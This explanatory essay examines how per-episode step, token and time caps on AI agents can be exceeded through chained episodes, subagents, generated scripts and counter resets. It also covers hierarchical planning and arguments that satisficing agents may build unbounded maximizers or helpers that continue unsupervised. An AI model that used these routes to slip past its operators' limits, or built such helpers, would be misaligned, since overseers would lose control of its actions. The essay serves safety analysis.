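# How step-limited AI agents can pursue long tasks through task decomposition, subagents and generated programs

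## What a per-episode limit counts and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that turns some of the model's text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the results to the model. A single task may take hundreds of actions. The people who build and run agents usually limit the steps, time, money or tokens that one run may use. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually bill by the token.

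An episode is one bounded run of an agent, from its start to its stop or reset. A per-episode limit caps what one episode may use. An agent under such a limit can still pursue long tasks, because the work can continue in later episodes, in subagents (agents it starts to do part of its task), or in a program it wrote and left running.

### How an agent runs

The scaffold is the software around the model that calls it, gives it tools and memory, and decides when to call it again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to call a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold carries it out, adds the output to the end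 of the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation for its agent toolkit. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. In the first pass through the loop, the agent runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the two relevant files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it reports success in plain text. If the operator (whoever runs the agent, as opposed to the builders who wrote the scaffold) had capped the loop at two passes, the scaffold would have stopped the agent before the edit.

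The model retains nothing between calls. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) calls a bare model a "stateless inference engine" and contrasts it with an agent, where a persistent loop around the model accumulates state. In Codex, the scaffold resends the whole conversation with every call, so the prompt keeps growing towards the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call. Before the window fills, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute. This can lose details, and Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file whose contents the scaffold inserts into every request. An agent can also record its progress in a file for a later run to read.

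An episode ends when the scaffold stops calling the model, but the files stay on disk, usually along with the transcript. Anthropic's toolkit can resume a saved session with its earlier context.

### The limits in use

| Limit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | Actions ahead that a planner examines before it picks the next one | How often the planner may choose again |
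| Steps or turns | Calls to the model within one run of the loop | The length of each call, and the work that a tool call sets off |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes over the whole run | Computing that needs no model |
| Context window | Text that fits into one call, input and output together | The number of calls, and anything in files |
| Wall-clock time | Time from start to stop | How much work goes on side by side |
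| Money | The price of the model calls on the meter | Calls on another account, and most ordinary computing |
| Recursion depth | Generations of subagents below the first agent | The number of subagents in each generation |

The word "turn" is used in two ways. *Setting Limits*, a guide to the software that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses to test models, defines a turn as one call to the model. Bolin uses the word for everything between a user's message and the agent's answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of fifty turns is tight under the first definition but barely restricts an agent under the second. "Step" is a safer word for one model call and any tool calls it requests. The number of steps is still only a loose measure of how much an agent does. The second and third passes in Anthropic's example each contained two or more tool calls, and a single tool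 call can start a program that runs for hours.

A token limit can run out much sooner than the length of the conversation suggests, because the whole conversation is sent to the model again at every step. Suppose the prompt starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with every step. After 50 steps the conversation is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 50,000 tokens, or 1,275,000. By default, UK AISI's software counts all of these. A tester can also have it count only the output, or a weighted mix such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output, so that the same limit allows a much longer run.

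A time limit can either include or exclude the time an agent spends waiting. UK AISI offers a working-time limit that excludes waits for a busy model or a person's approval. This limit also doesn't count background processes that run during those waits. UK AISI's guide warns that a run can last much longer than its working limit, and advises setting a limit on clock time as well. Docker, a software company whose agent tool has a similar cap, counts only working time because the limit could otherwise run out while the user is on a break.

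Every counter also resets at some point. That point matters more than the units, because whoever can trigger the reset gets the full allowance again. Docker's budget accumulates across all the messages in a session, but the documentation describes it as a per-session ceiling, so a new session starts a new budget. Restarting the server also resets Docker's counters, even when the old conversation resumes. In Anthropic's toolkit, the spending cap covers subagents too, but a command that clears the conversation starts the budget over. The cap on passes can restart sooner, when the agent reaches a message still waiting in the queue.

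### Short aims, short searches and short runs

An agent's horizon is how far into the future it tries to bring about results. Three different things can be short, and people often confuse them when they speak as if a cap on steps shortened the horizon.

The first is the objective. A myopic agent values only what happens within a short period, such as its own episode. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) points out that myopia in an automated system is a design choice, giving the example of bidding and pricing software that maximizes whatever per-period objective its builders coded. Such a pricing program can run for years without ever giving up money now to earn more later.

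An agent with a short objective can still behave far-sightedly if someone else judges which steps will help later. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which the agent receives, for each step, the immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer, who favours steps that look useful for the rest of the task. The agent has no reason to learn a long, opaque scheme, because that would earn it neither more reward nor more approval. It may still learn steps that serve a distant goal, provided the overseer can see how they help.

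An agent whose search is limited may care about distant results but be unable to foresee them. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) considers planners that choose experiments, some of which become possible only after a chain of building work. If a planner ranks actions only by what it expects to observe within a fixed number of steps, and the chain is longer than that, it rates the first piece of building work no higher than doing nothing. A planner with a somewhat longer lookahead can solve the same task, but for any fixed lookahead there is a task that needs one more step. The result does not cover planners that add a separate estimate of long-run value.

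An agent with a short-term objective can behave the same way as one that only searches a few steps ahead. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) notes that an agent may optimize over a shorter horizon than the person it works for, either because its builders programmed it that way or because it lacks the computing power to plan further ahead. In the paper's model of an agent that must survive on a budget, a short horizon makes the agent take more risk. It picks a risky action with 100 steps left, but no longer does so when the number of steps left is above a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200.

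Under a limit on the run, the cap described at the start of this section, the scaffold stops the agent after a set number of steps. This does not restrict the agent's aims or its planning. An agent with 50 steps can work towards a result a year away, plan the whole route, use its steps on the first part and save the rest of the plan in a file. Chess programs have all three limits. The objective extends to the end of the game, the search covers some number of moves, and the clock limits the run.

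### Ten thousand documents in fifty steps

An office might want 10,000 documents checked for errors by an agent capped at 50 steps per episode. If each document takes one step and the agent needs ten more to read its instructions, save its results and report, one episode covers 40 documents.

The simplest way to continue past the limit is to run a chain of episodes. The agent records in a file which documents it has finished, and the next episode starts from that record. The job is complete after 250 episodes, which take up to 12,500 steps in total, with no more than 50 in any episode. Splitting a task into parts that each fit within one episode is called task decomposition, and here a simple list is enough to do it.

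Subagents can do the parts in parallel. If the first agent uses one step to start each subagent and keeps ten for itself, it can start 40, which together cover 1,600 documents. That is not enough. But if each of the 40 can start 40 more, the bottom layer has 1,600 agents and can cover 64,000 documents, still without any agent exceeding the cap. Whether the office can get its documents checked this way depends on the recursion depth the scaffold permits, which the step cap does not set. Stopping the first agent also does not necessarily stop the others. Foster points out that child agents may outlive their parent, each with its own goals and accumulated context.

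The agent can also write a program. If the check is mechanical, such as whether every document carries a date and a reference number, the agent can look at a few documents, write a script, test it, run it on all 10,000 and read the summary, perhaps eight steps in total. The script calls no model, so token use barely rises. If the check takes judgement, the program can call a model once per document. Those 10,000 model calls don't count as steps for the agent that wrote the program, and a token or money cap would cover them only if their usage counted toward it.

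These methods are ordinary practice. For large jobs, Anthropic's guide to working with its coding agent recommends almost exactly the office's method. The agent lists the files that need changing, perhaps 2,000 of them, and writes a script that starts a fresh run for each, which is tried on two or three files before it goes through the rest. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a command under which a second model checks the user's stated goal whenever the agent tries to stop, and sends it back to work if the goal is unmet. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* presents a feature that combines these routes. The agent writes scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents, after the user has confirmed the first such run. The announcement's main example is a translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another, which produced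 roughly 750,000 lines in eleven days and was not an attempt to evade a limit. Caps on single runs exist largely for the reason UK AISI gives, that models get stuck on tasks they have no realistic prospect of finishing, and commands sometimes hang.

A per-episode limit raises a safety question when someone meant it to bound what the whole system can do. Even if an agent can't do much damage in 50 steps, an operator can't conclude that it needs little watching when it runs for 250 episodes in a row or leaves a script running after it stops. The cap may still have some value if a person starts each episode, because they can read the notes at every stop and decline to go on. Starting episodes with a script removes that chance unless somebody builds it in.

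### Where the wish for bounded agents comes from

In 1955, Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed replacing the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory with one whose information and computing power were limited. Such a chooser can settle for an option that is good enough. In the economist's example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one after another, and he only has to check whether each one reaches that price. Simon also tried a related method on two chess positions. There are about 10^24 legal continuations over sixteen moves, eight for each player, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for clearly won positions instead of the best one. His Nobel lecture (1978) described the general rule, satisficing, in which the chooser forms an aspiration about how good an option should be, searches, and takes the first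 option that meets it. The aspiration rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce.

Simon treated satisficing as a way to cope with limits, while writers on AI safety adopted it as a limit worth imposing. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a generally capable AI that carries out a series of human orders, such as painting one car pink, each of which it can complete with bounded effort. The entry contrasts this with a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own authority. The task-directed AI's goal must itself be bounded, so that once the task is done, further effort doesn't improve the outcome by the AI's own measure. A step cap doesn't bound the goal in this way. It is a separate question whether a formal satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected result reaches a threshold, has a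 bounded goal in this sense when its options include building another agent.

Simon's lecture lists satisficing with two other procedures that make intractable decisions tractable: replacing a global goal with tangible subgoals whose achievement people can observe, and dividing the decision among many specialists who are coordinated through communication and authority. He thought the elaborate organizations of modern production and government could only be understood as ways to cope with the narrow limits of the people inside them.

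## Why a chain of short searches can replace one long search

One of Simon's ways of coping with limited computing power was to replace a distant goal with nearer subgoals, which can reduce the number of action sequences a planner has to search. Suppose a planner has to find a sequence of d actions that leads from the present state to a goal. If b actions are possible at each step, there are b^d sequences to try. If the planner also knows some states that a good plan passes through, and these divide the route into k equal parts, it can search for each part separately. Each search covers b^(d/k) sequences, so the total is k·b^(d/k).

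If each step has ten choices, a single search for a 20-step plan covers 10^20 sequences. Four searches of five steps cover 10^5 each, or 4 × 10^5 altogether. At a million sequences per second, the single search takes about three million years and the four short ones take less than half a second. A planner that can look only five steps ahead can therefore find the 20-step plan by running four times.

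Like subgoals, a good estimate of each state's long-run value can replace a long lookahead search. A model that processes only a little text at a time can also carry out a longer computation if it runs in a loop with a memory.

### Getting subgoals from a rough plan

In the example, the subgoals were given, but a planner usually has to find them. One way is to solve a simplified version of the problem first, as a traveller might choose flights before working out how to reach the airport. Knoblock (1991), in *Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving*, showed that a hierarchy of such simplified versions can cut the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, and gave assumptions under which it does. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, credit the same finding to Richard Korf's 1987 quantitative analysis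 of planning as search.

Their derivation includes the work of finding the rough plan. Finding a 16-step plan directly, with ten choices per step, means searching 10^16 possibilities. A rough plan of four steps has 10^4 possibilities, if the simplified problem also offers ten choices at each step. Filling in each of the four gaps adds another 10^4, for a total of 5 × 10^4. Using more levels reduces the search further. A planner that starts with a two-step plan and expands every step into two, three times over, solves 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 two-step problems. Each has 100 possibilities, so the total is 1,500. Doubling the length of the plan about doubles the work with this method, but squares it with direct search.

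Montgomery and Durfee then gave the pieces to separate agents, which could fill all the gaps at one level at the same time. They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The simplified versions leave out the smallest disks. Without the hierarchy, a single agent's solution time grew exponentially with the length of the solution. With the hierarchy it grew linearly, and with several agents only logarithmically. But the agents' combined processor time was higher than a single agent's, because they had to send messages and keep track of one another.

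The puzzle suits the method unusually well because its subproblems are equal in size, the number of levels grows with the problem, and the planner never has to undo one subproblem's solution to solve another. In a second test, on robots coordinating deliveries, the hierarchy still helped even though many of the assumptions failed. When Montgomery and Durfee relaxed the assumptions further, the hierarchy only added overhead.

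### Wrong subgoals and subgoals that interact

The saving depends on where the subgoals divide the plan. If they split the 20-step plan into parts of 17, 1, 1 and 1 steps, the search must try 10^17 + 30 sequences, almost all of them in the longest part, and still takes about three thousand years.

When parts of a problem interact, the planner also has to find one plan that solves all of them at once, as Bacchus and Yang point out in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. If two of the four five-step parts interact, searching them together involves 10^10 possibilities. If all four interact, the number is back to 10^20. A programmer has the same problem after splitting a program into two modules when neither design makes sense without the other.

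A rough plan can also turn out to be impossible once the planner tries to fill in the details, and the planner must then go back and try another. Bacchus and Yang modelled this with two numbers: B, the number of ways to expand a rough plan at the next level, and p, the probability that a given plan can work at that level. When p is 1, the planner keeps the full saving. When p is below 1/B, it keeps most of the saving because it finds dead ends early, but they found this range to be of little practical use, since B is usually large. When p is between 1/B and 1, the work grows by a factor of about pB for every level of the hierarchy. With ten possible expansions and a 50% chance that a plan works, each extra level multiplies the work by about five. The model is consistent with experiments on two planners, Abstrips and AbTweak, in which the hierarchy helped only where most rough plans were workable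 and sometimes slowed the planner down elsewhere.

*Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) uses Rubik's Cube to show a different difficulty. The goal divides naturally into subgoals, one for each small cube in its proper place. But every published method moves some of the finished pieces out of place, at least temporarily, to position the rest. Korf called a set of subgoals serializable if the solver can achieve them in some order without ever undoing an earlier one. The cube's natural subgoals are not serializable, so a planner that never disturbs finished subgoals will fail on such problems. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes a planner that first tries to reach the next goal while leaving the earlier ones alone, and if that fails, searches again without the restriction.

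Korf's own remedy was to learn macros, which are fixed sequences of moves that break earlier subgoals, then restore them and achieve one more. Learning the whole set took about as long as solving one scrambled cube without macros. A solver learns the macros once and can reuse them on every later cube.

Even serializable subgoals don't guarantee a short solution. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) describes problems with n serializable subgoals that need solutions exponentially long in n. Dividing the search can't remove those steps. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) notes that putting subgoals in a fixed order substantially speeds up planning for some useful classes of problem, but doesn't reduce its worst-case complexity, and can increase it if the planner has to try many orders.

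The figure of b^d also overstates how much many planners would search without subgoals, because it assumes they try every possible path. Knoblock (1990), in *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, found that the gain from a hierarchy depends mostly on how much of the space the plain search would have explored. The gain was exponential compared with a search that covers the whole space, and smaller compared with one that follows a single path and backs up when stuck. In a small grid example from *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020), a search guided by the distance to the goal visited 28 squares with no subgoal and 13 with the best single subgoal. That saving is useful but far smaller than a factor of 10^14.

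### The cost of choosing subgoals

Finding the best subgoals can be harder than the planning they are meant to save. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) studies options, which are multi-step actions that a planner can treat as single moves. It shows that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets a standard planning method finish within a given number of passes. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case. The problem stays NP-hard even when every action's outcome is certain, and approximating the smallest set is also hard.

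Planners can often succeed with subgoals that are only adequate. *Visual scoping operations for physical assembly* (2021) compares programs that assemble 16 target shapes. One program planned its whole sequence of subgoals in advance. Another used "scoping", which means choosing one region of the shape as the next subgoal and building it before choosing another. Scoping was nearly as successful as the full planner and used a similar amount of computation to plan actions, but far less to choose subgoals. Choosing subgoals one at a time can therefore sometimes work, though it would do poorly on a task where building an early region blocks a later one.

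### One step of lookahead with exact values

Korf mentions a set of subgoals for Rubik's Cube that a solver never has to undo, where each subgoal is to get one move closer to the finished cube. But recognising which positions are closer takes either brute-force search or an exhaustive table. Korf computed such a table for the 2×2×2 cube, which has 3,674,160 positions, none more than 11 moves from the goal. A solver with this table needs to look only one twist ahead. It looks up the position after each possible twist and takes one that lowers the distance, so it finishes any scramble in at most 11 moves. The standard cube has about 4 × 10^19 positions, far too many for such a table.

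The table is an example of a value function, which gives the best total result obtainable from each state. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines it by relating each state's value to the values of the states that can follow:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a is an action, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all such states. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

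A carpenter with some timber can sell it for $30 or spend $10 to cut it into parts. The parts sell for $10, or the carpenter can spend another $10 to assemble them into a table, which sells for $100. The four states are timber, parts, table and sold. Every outcome is certain, and future money is not discounted (γ = 1). Nothing happens after a sale, so "sold" has a value of zero. Working backwards, the table is worth $100, the parts $90 and the timber $80.

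| State | Option | Money now | Value of the next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | Sell | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Timber | Cut into parts | −$10 | $90 | $80 |
| Parts | Sell | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Parts | Assemble | −$10 | $100 | $90 |
| Table | Sell | $100 | $0 | $100 |

A planner that looks one step ahead and counts only the money sells the timber for $30. Looking two steps ahead doesn't help, since cutting the timber and selling the parts brings in nothing overall. The planner has to look three steps ahead to take the table's price into account. But a planner that looks one step ahead and adds the value of the next state compares $30 for selling the timber with $80 for cutting it, and cuts it. It then compares $10 for selling the parts with $90 for assembling the table, and assembles it. In every state it acts as a planner with unlimited lookahead would, because the next state's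 value already includes everything that can follow from it.

A cap on lookahead therefore restricts an agent that must work out distant consequences during a run, but has little effect on one that has already learned long-run values. This is why the limit described in *Capability-Gated Planning* applies to planners without an estimate of those values. In the training method from *MONA*, the overseer's approval provides the same kind of judgement from outside the agent. Someone or something still has to do the long calculation, but can do it before the episode starts, during training or while building a table, so the limit on the run doesn't apply to it.

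The estimates do have to be good. If the carpenter thinks the parts are worth $35 instead of $90, cutting the timber appears to be worth only $25, so the carpenter sells it uncut for $30. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds the loss from such errors. If no state's estimate is off by more than ε, and the planner knows exactly what its actions do, looking one step ahead loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best possible behaviour, where γ is the discount. With exact values the loss is zero. With errors of up to $1, it is at most $18 for a discount of 0.9 and $198 for a discount of 0.99. Small errors can therefore lead to large losses when the distant future counts for a lot. The full bound has further terms for a planner that is also mistaken about the effects of its actions.

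*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) shows that planning several steps ahead is more robust to certain errors in the value estimates than looking only one step ahead, since the planner works out the first few steps itself and relies on the estimates only after that. A cap on lookahead therefore matters more when the estimates are poor, as Korf's were when he had no table. He tried four plausible measures of progress on the small cube, such as the number of pieces in the right place, and none correlated positively with closeness to the goal.

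### A bounded model with a memory and a loop

Subgoals and value estimates both reduce the search in a single run. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) addresses what a chain of small runs can compute. It proves that a language model with a limited input can carry out any computation if it has an external memory and a loop that keeps calling it.

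Without those additions, a model that reads at most a fixed number of tokens and always gives the same output for the same input is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine cannot check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long texts, because it can keep track of only a limited number of open brackets. A Turing machine removes this restriction by adding an unlimited tape to a finite set of rules. At each step it reads one cell of the tape and, depending on the symbol there and its current state, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters a new state. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it on the tape. Schuurmans chose a very small universal machine, U15,2, which has 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

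The memory in the construction is a list of named entries. Numbered entries hold the cells of the tape, an entry called "i" holds the current position, and one called "op" holds the next prompt. Each of the machine's 15 states has its own prompt. A short program then repeats the same cycle:

1. It takes the prompt from "op" and inserts the symbol at the current position.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
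3. It reads the model's output for instructions to change the memory, and carries them out.
4. It starts again, unless "op" now holds the word "halt".

In state A, for instance, the rule for a 0 is to leave the 0, move right and enter state B. The prompt gives worked examples of if-then choices, followed by A's rule with the 0 filled in. The model answers with a line that puts B's prompt into "op", writes 0 in the current cell and adds one to "i". If the symbol were a 1, the correct line would write 1, move right and keep the machine in A.

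The proof then needs only a finite check. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state follows the same rule for both symbols, so there are 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all of them on Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with output randomness switched off, and every answer was correct. Since each step of any run uses one of those prompts, and the model always answers a given prompt the same way, the simulation stays correct however long the loop runs. He also restricted the surrounding program to simple operations, such as matching patterns and adding to a counter, so that it could not perform universal computation on its own.

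The model contributes very little here, and a lookup table with 29 rows could replace it. Memory and repetition allow the chain of calls to compute without a fixed limit, even though no call has to handle more than one cell of the tape. The result is therefore directly relevant to per-episode limits.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model can simulate a universal Turing machine even without an external memory, if it can keep producing text indefinitely. The text serves as the memory, arranged as a circular queue. A cap on the tokens in one run would stop this version, but not the 2023 version if each call counted as a new run, because its program keeps everything the next call needs.

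### What universality leaves open

A proof that a system can compute something does not show how long the computation will take. In Schuurmans's construction, each call moves the machine by one cell. At one call per second, a million steps would take more than eleven days, and a universal machine this small needs many steps to simulate one step of another machine. The proof also assumes unlimited memory and unlimited calls, but any real budget for the whole chain limits how long the computation can run.

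The construction was also fragile. Schuurmans reports that it did not work with every model he considered and that the prompts took effort to design. Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably handle instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise the other", so he rewrote them using only "if" and "then". For the same reason, he could not cleanly simulate another small universal machine, with six states and four symbols. These were weaknesses of an early model, but any chain of calls needs either very reliable steps or a way to catch mistakes, because errors accumulate.

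Universality also doesn't give the system an aim. The same loop can sort a list, search for a proof or run forever to no purpose, depending on what is on the tape. Flan-U-PaLM worked without a plan that extended over the calls. Schuurmans chose the machine, wrote the prompts and started the loop. An agent that extends its own horizon would have to do some of this itself, and a proof about computing power cannot show whether it would.

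### Choosing the parts, carrying the state and restarting

In all three substitutes for a long search, something outside the short run has to choose the subgoals, or supply values or prompts that do the same job. Something also has to carry the state from one run to the next and start each new run. In the Towers of Hanoi test, Montgomery and Durfee supplied the hierarchy and decided in advance how to share out the pieces. The carpenter with exact values needs no list of subgoals, but still has to know whether the material on the bench is timber or parts, and choose again after every step.

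The office with 10,000 documents depends on the same arrangements. If the agent's record of finished documents disappears between episodes, each of the 250 episodes may check the same first 40. If nothing starts the second episode, the job also ends after 40 documents. If the list splits documents that only make sense together across different episodes, all 250 episodes can finish and still miss errors. The 50-step cap does not determine any of these arrangements, which a builder, an operator or the agent itself can make.

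## The argument that a satisficer has reason to build a maximizer

Designers can try to limit an agent's aims by making it a satisficer, which accepts any option that reaches its threshold, rather than a maximizer, which picks the option with the highest expected result. A satisficer that has to make ten paperclips gains nothing from making a million. But if it can start other agents or rewrite its own code, it can also get its ten paperclips by handing the job to a maximizer, which has no threshold.

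Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that building a maximizer is often the easiest way for a satisficer to meet its goal. The argument shows that building one is an acceptable option for many satisficers, and in special cases that they have to. In other cases, what a satisficer does depends on how it chooses among acceptable options and how easy a maximizer is to build.

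### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's agent has a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number. Here the number is simply how many paperclips there are. The expected utility, E(U), is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With a threshold of 9, the agent is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. The argument has four steps:

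1. A maximizer of U always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. A satisficer sometimes makes a different one.
2. E(U) is therefore at least as high with a maximizer of U at work as with a satisficer of U at work.
3. If the satisficer has a strategy that would reach the threshold, a maximizer that took over the strategy would reach it too.
4. The strategy may be complicated, while an agent that can improve itself may find it simple to become a maximizer.

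Armstrong concludes that becoming a maximizer is then the easier way to reach the threshold. People should assume that satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers, unless very good programming prevents every variant of this move.

The second step compares two agents that differ only in how they decide. A maximizer with a less accurate picture of the world could easily do worse than a well-informed satisficer. Armstrong also makes an exception for cases where others penalize an agent for being a maximizer. For example, a wire supplier might refuse to sell to one. The new agent also has to maximize exactly the same U, which may be hard to arrange.

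### A game show that calls for a maximizer

A commenter on Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally has a threshold of 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10.

A satisficer who wins the toss takes the 9, because they meet the threshold. Sally can foresee this before the toss and compare her prospects:

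| Sally's choice before the toss | If she loses | If she wins | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain a satisficer | 8 | 9 | ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 |
| Become a maximizer | 8 | 10 | ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 |

In an example Armstrong added to the post, a satisficer would fall short of her threshold if she remained a satisficer but would reach it if she became a maximizer, so she rewrites herself as one.

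The argument works only for some thresholds. If Sally's threshold were 8.5 or lower, she could meet it without rewriting herself, and if it were above 9, no strategy would reach it. The argument also requires Sally to make each decision separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong thought this supported the conclusion, because a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would already behave like a maximizer here. Another commenter replied that the two still differ whenever several strategies meet the threshold, because the satisficer can then choose among them by its usual rule.

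Even if Sally decides one move at a time, she doesn't need to become a maximizer. She could instead raise her threshold to 10 or make a binding promise to refuse the first prize. The example therefore shows only that a satisficer can have reason to change how it will decide later.

### A threshold on the expectation or a cap on the utility

People use the word "satisficer" for two designs that behave differently. Armstrong's satisficer has a threshold on expected utility, so it accepts any option with an expected 9 paperclips or more. The other design caps utility at 9, so a million paperclips are worth the same as nine, and the agent maximizes the expected value of this capped utility.

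The two agents respond differently to a gamble proposed in the comments on Armstrong's post. It offers a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, and otherwise none. The expected number of paperclips is 10, so the agent with the threshold accepts the gamble, although it will almost certainly end up with none. The agent with the cap values the gamble at 9 × 10^-100 and strongly prefers making nine paperclips.

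In Sally's game, the capped agent has an expected utility of 8.5 whatever it does, because 9 and 10 paperclips are worth the same to it. This gives it no reason to become a maximizer, but it already maximizes its expected capped utility. Arbital's *Mild optimization* shows how little a cap may restrain such an agent, using the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of a pink car above one with a 0.999 probability, so it can always gain a little by making a pink car more certain. It would turn all the matter within reach into pink cars if it could and if this made at least one pink car slightly more probable.

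Arbital's entry then combines the two designs by letting the AI carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of a pink car. This AI can settle for an ordinary plan. But a plan with a probability of 0.99999999 also meets the threshold, so the AI may still hand the job to a maximizer.

### Allowed, preferred or required

When two options are both above its threshold, a satisficer has no reason to prefer the one with the higher expected utility. If an agent with a threshold of 9 paperclips expects 9.5 from making them itself and a million from building a maximizer, either option is acceptable. Armstrong's inequality therefore makes building the maximizer permissible. The agent has to build it only when every other option falls below the threshold, as in Sally's game.

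Armstrong agreed in the comments that a satisficer is indifferent between acceptable options and needs a tie-breaker. The definition doesn't include one. If the agent takes the first acceptable option it finds, as Simon's house seller does with offers, the result depends on the order of its search. If it chooses at random, the result depends on how many of the acceptable options involve a maximizer. If it chooses the option that takes the least effort, the result depends on how much effort it takes to build a maximizer.

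The fourth step of Armstrong's argument matters here. Suppose that making the paperclips takes an agent 40 steps, and starting an existing optimizer takes three. An agent that saves effort starts the optimizer. If it first had to write the optimizer, and this took 400 steps, it would make the paperclips itself. In software, using an optimizer is often less work than doing the task directly. A text model can answer a request for a plan with a program that searches for the best plan. According to Arbital's entry, at many points in a system, taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy to program as taking a random high-ranked one. People similarly build machines when that is less work than doing the job themselves.

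### Which options a random choice favours

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) analysed satisficers that choose at random, with equal probability, among all options at or above a utility threshold. In their simplest example, from the video game Pac-Man, the agent can either run into a ghost and die at once, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3, so two outcomes are always acceptable.

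There are six ways to assign the utilities. In two of them, death is worth 0, so the agent always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are acceptable, so it survives half the time. Death is never more likely than survival, because the agent survives in two of the three outcomes.

The general theorem applies to two sets of outcomes, A and B, where B contains n copies of A, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn A into n different parts of B, as swapping death with the cherry or the apple does here. Of all the ways to reassign the same utilities, at least n times as many make B the more probable set as make A the more probable one. In this framework, an agent seeks power when it keeps many outcomes available, for instance by staying alive. This tendency to seek power holds for satisficers, maximizers and even agents that minimize utility, so a modest threshold doesn't remove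 it.

The proof assumes finitely many outcomes and swaps that leave the set of available options unchanged. It also gives every reassignment of the utilities equal weight, but designers choose utilities for a purpose and may choose unusual ones. The theorem is not about building other agents, and it supports Armstrong's conclusion only where starting a powerful helper opens up many more outcomes than doing the job directly.

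### Consistent but not stable

In Arbital's entry, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes satisficing as "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable". Satisficing is consistent because a satisficer that examines its own way of deciding finds it acceptable and would build another satisficer. But the satisficer also finds other ways of deciding acceptable, including maximizing, so satisficing isn't stable.

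A maximizer that foresees the consequences would not normally turn itself into a satisficer, because it would expect to lose utility. So in a chain of agents that each choose how the next one decides, the change from satisficer to maximizer is easier to make than to reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 250 episodes in the office's document job had a 1% chance of starting a maximizer, and that no maximizer ever changed back. The chance of having a maximizer by the end would be about 92%. A tie-breaker that rarely selects a maximizer therefore offers little protection in a long chain.

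The entry allows that optimization can stay mild in one case, where all the agent's thinking runs on fixed, known algorithms that satisfice and never maximize, and the agent builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. Few useful agents would meet this condition. Even a thermostat pushes one part of the world towards a particular state, so it is hard to draw a line between tools and optimizers.

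### A helper that continues after the satisficer stops

A satisficer can also remain a satisficer and build a maximizer alongside itself, which one of Armstrong's commenters considered the real problem. A simple and effective way to reach a threshold is often to build a helper that gathers resources without limit, and the helper may continue unsupervised after the satisficer has stopped. Another commenter noted that the helper doesn't need to be a maximizer to be dangerous, and gave the example of a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself.

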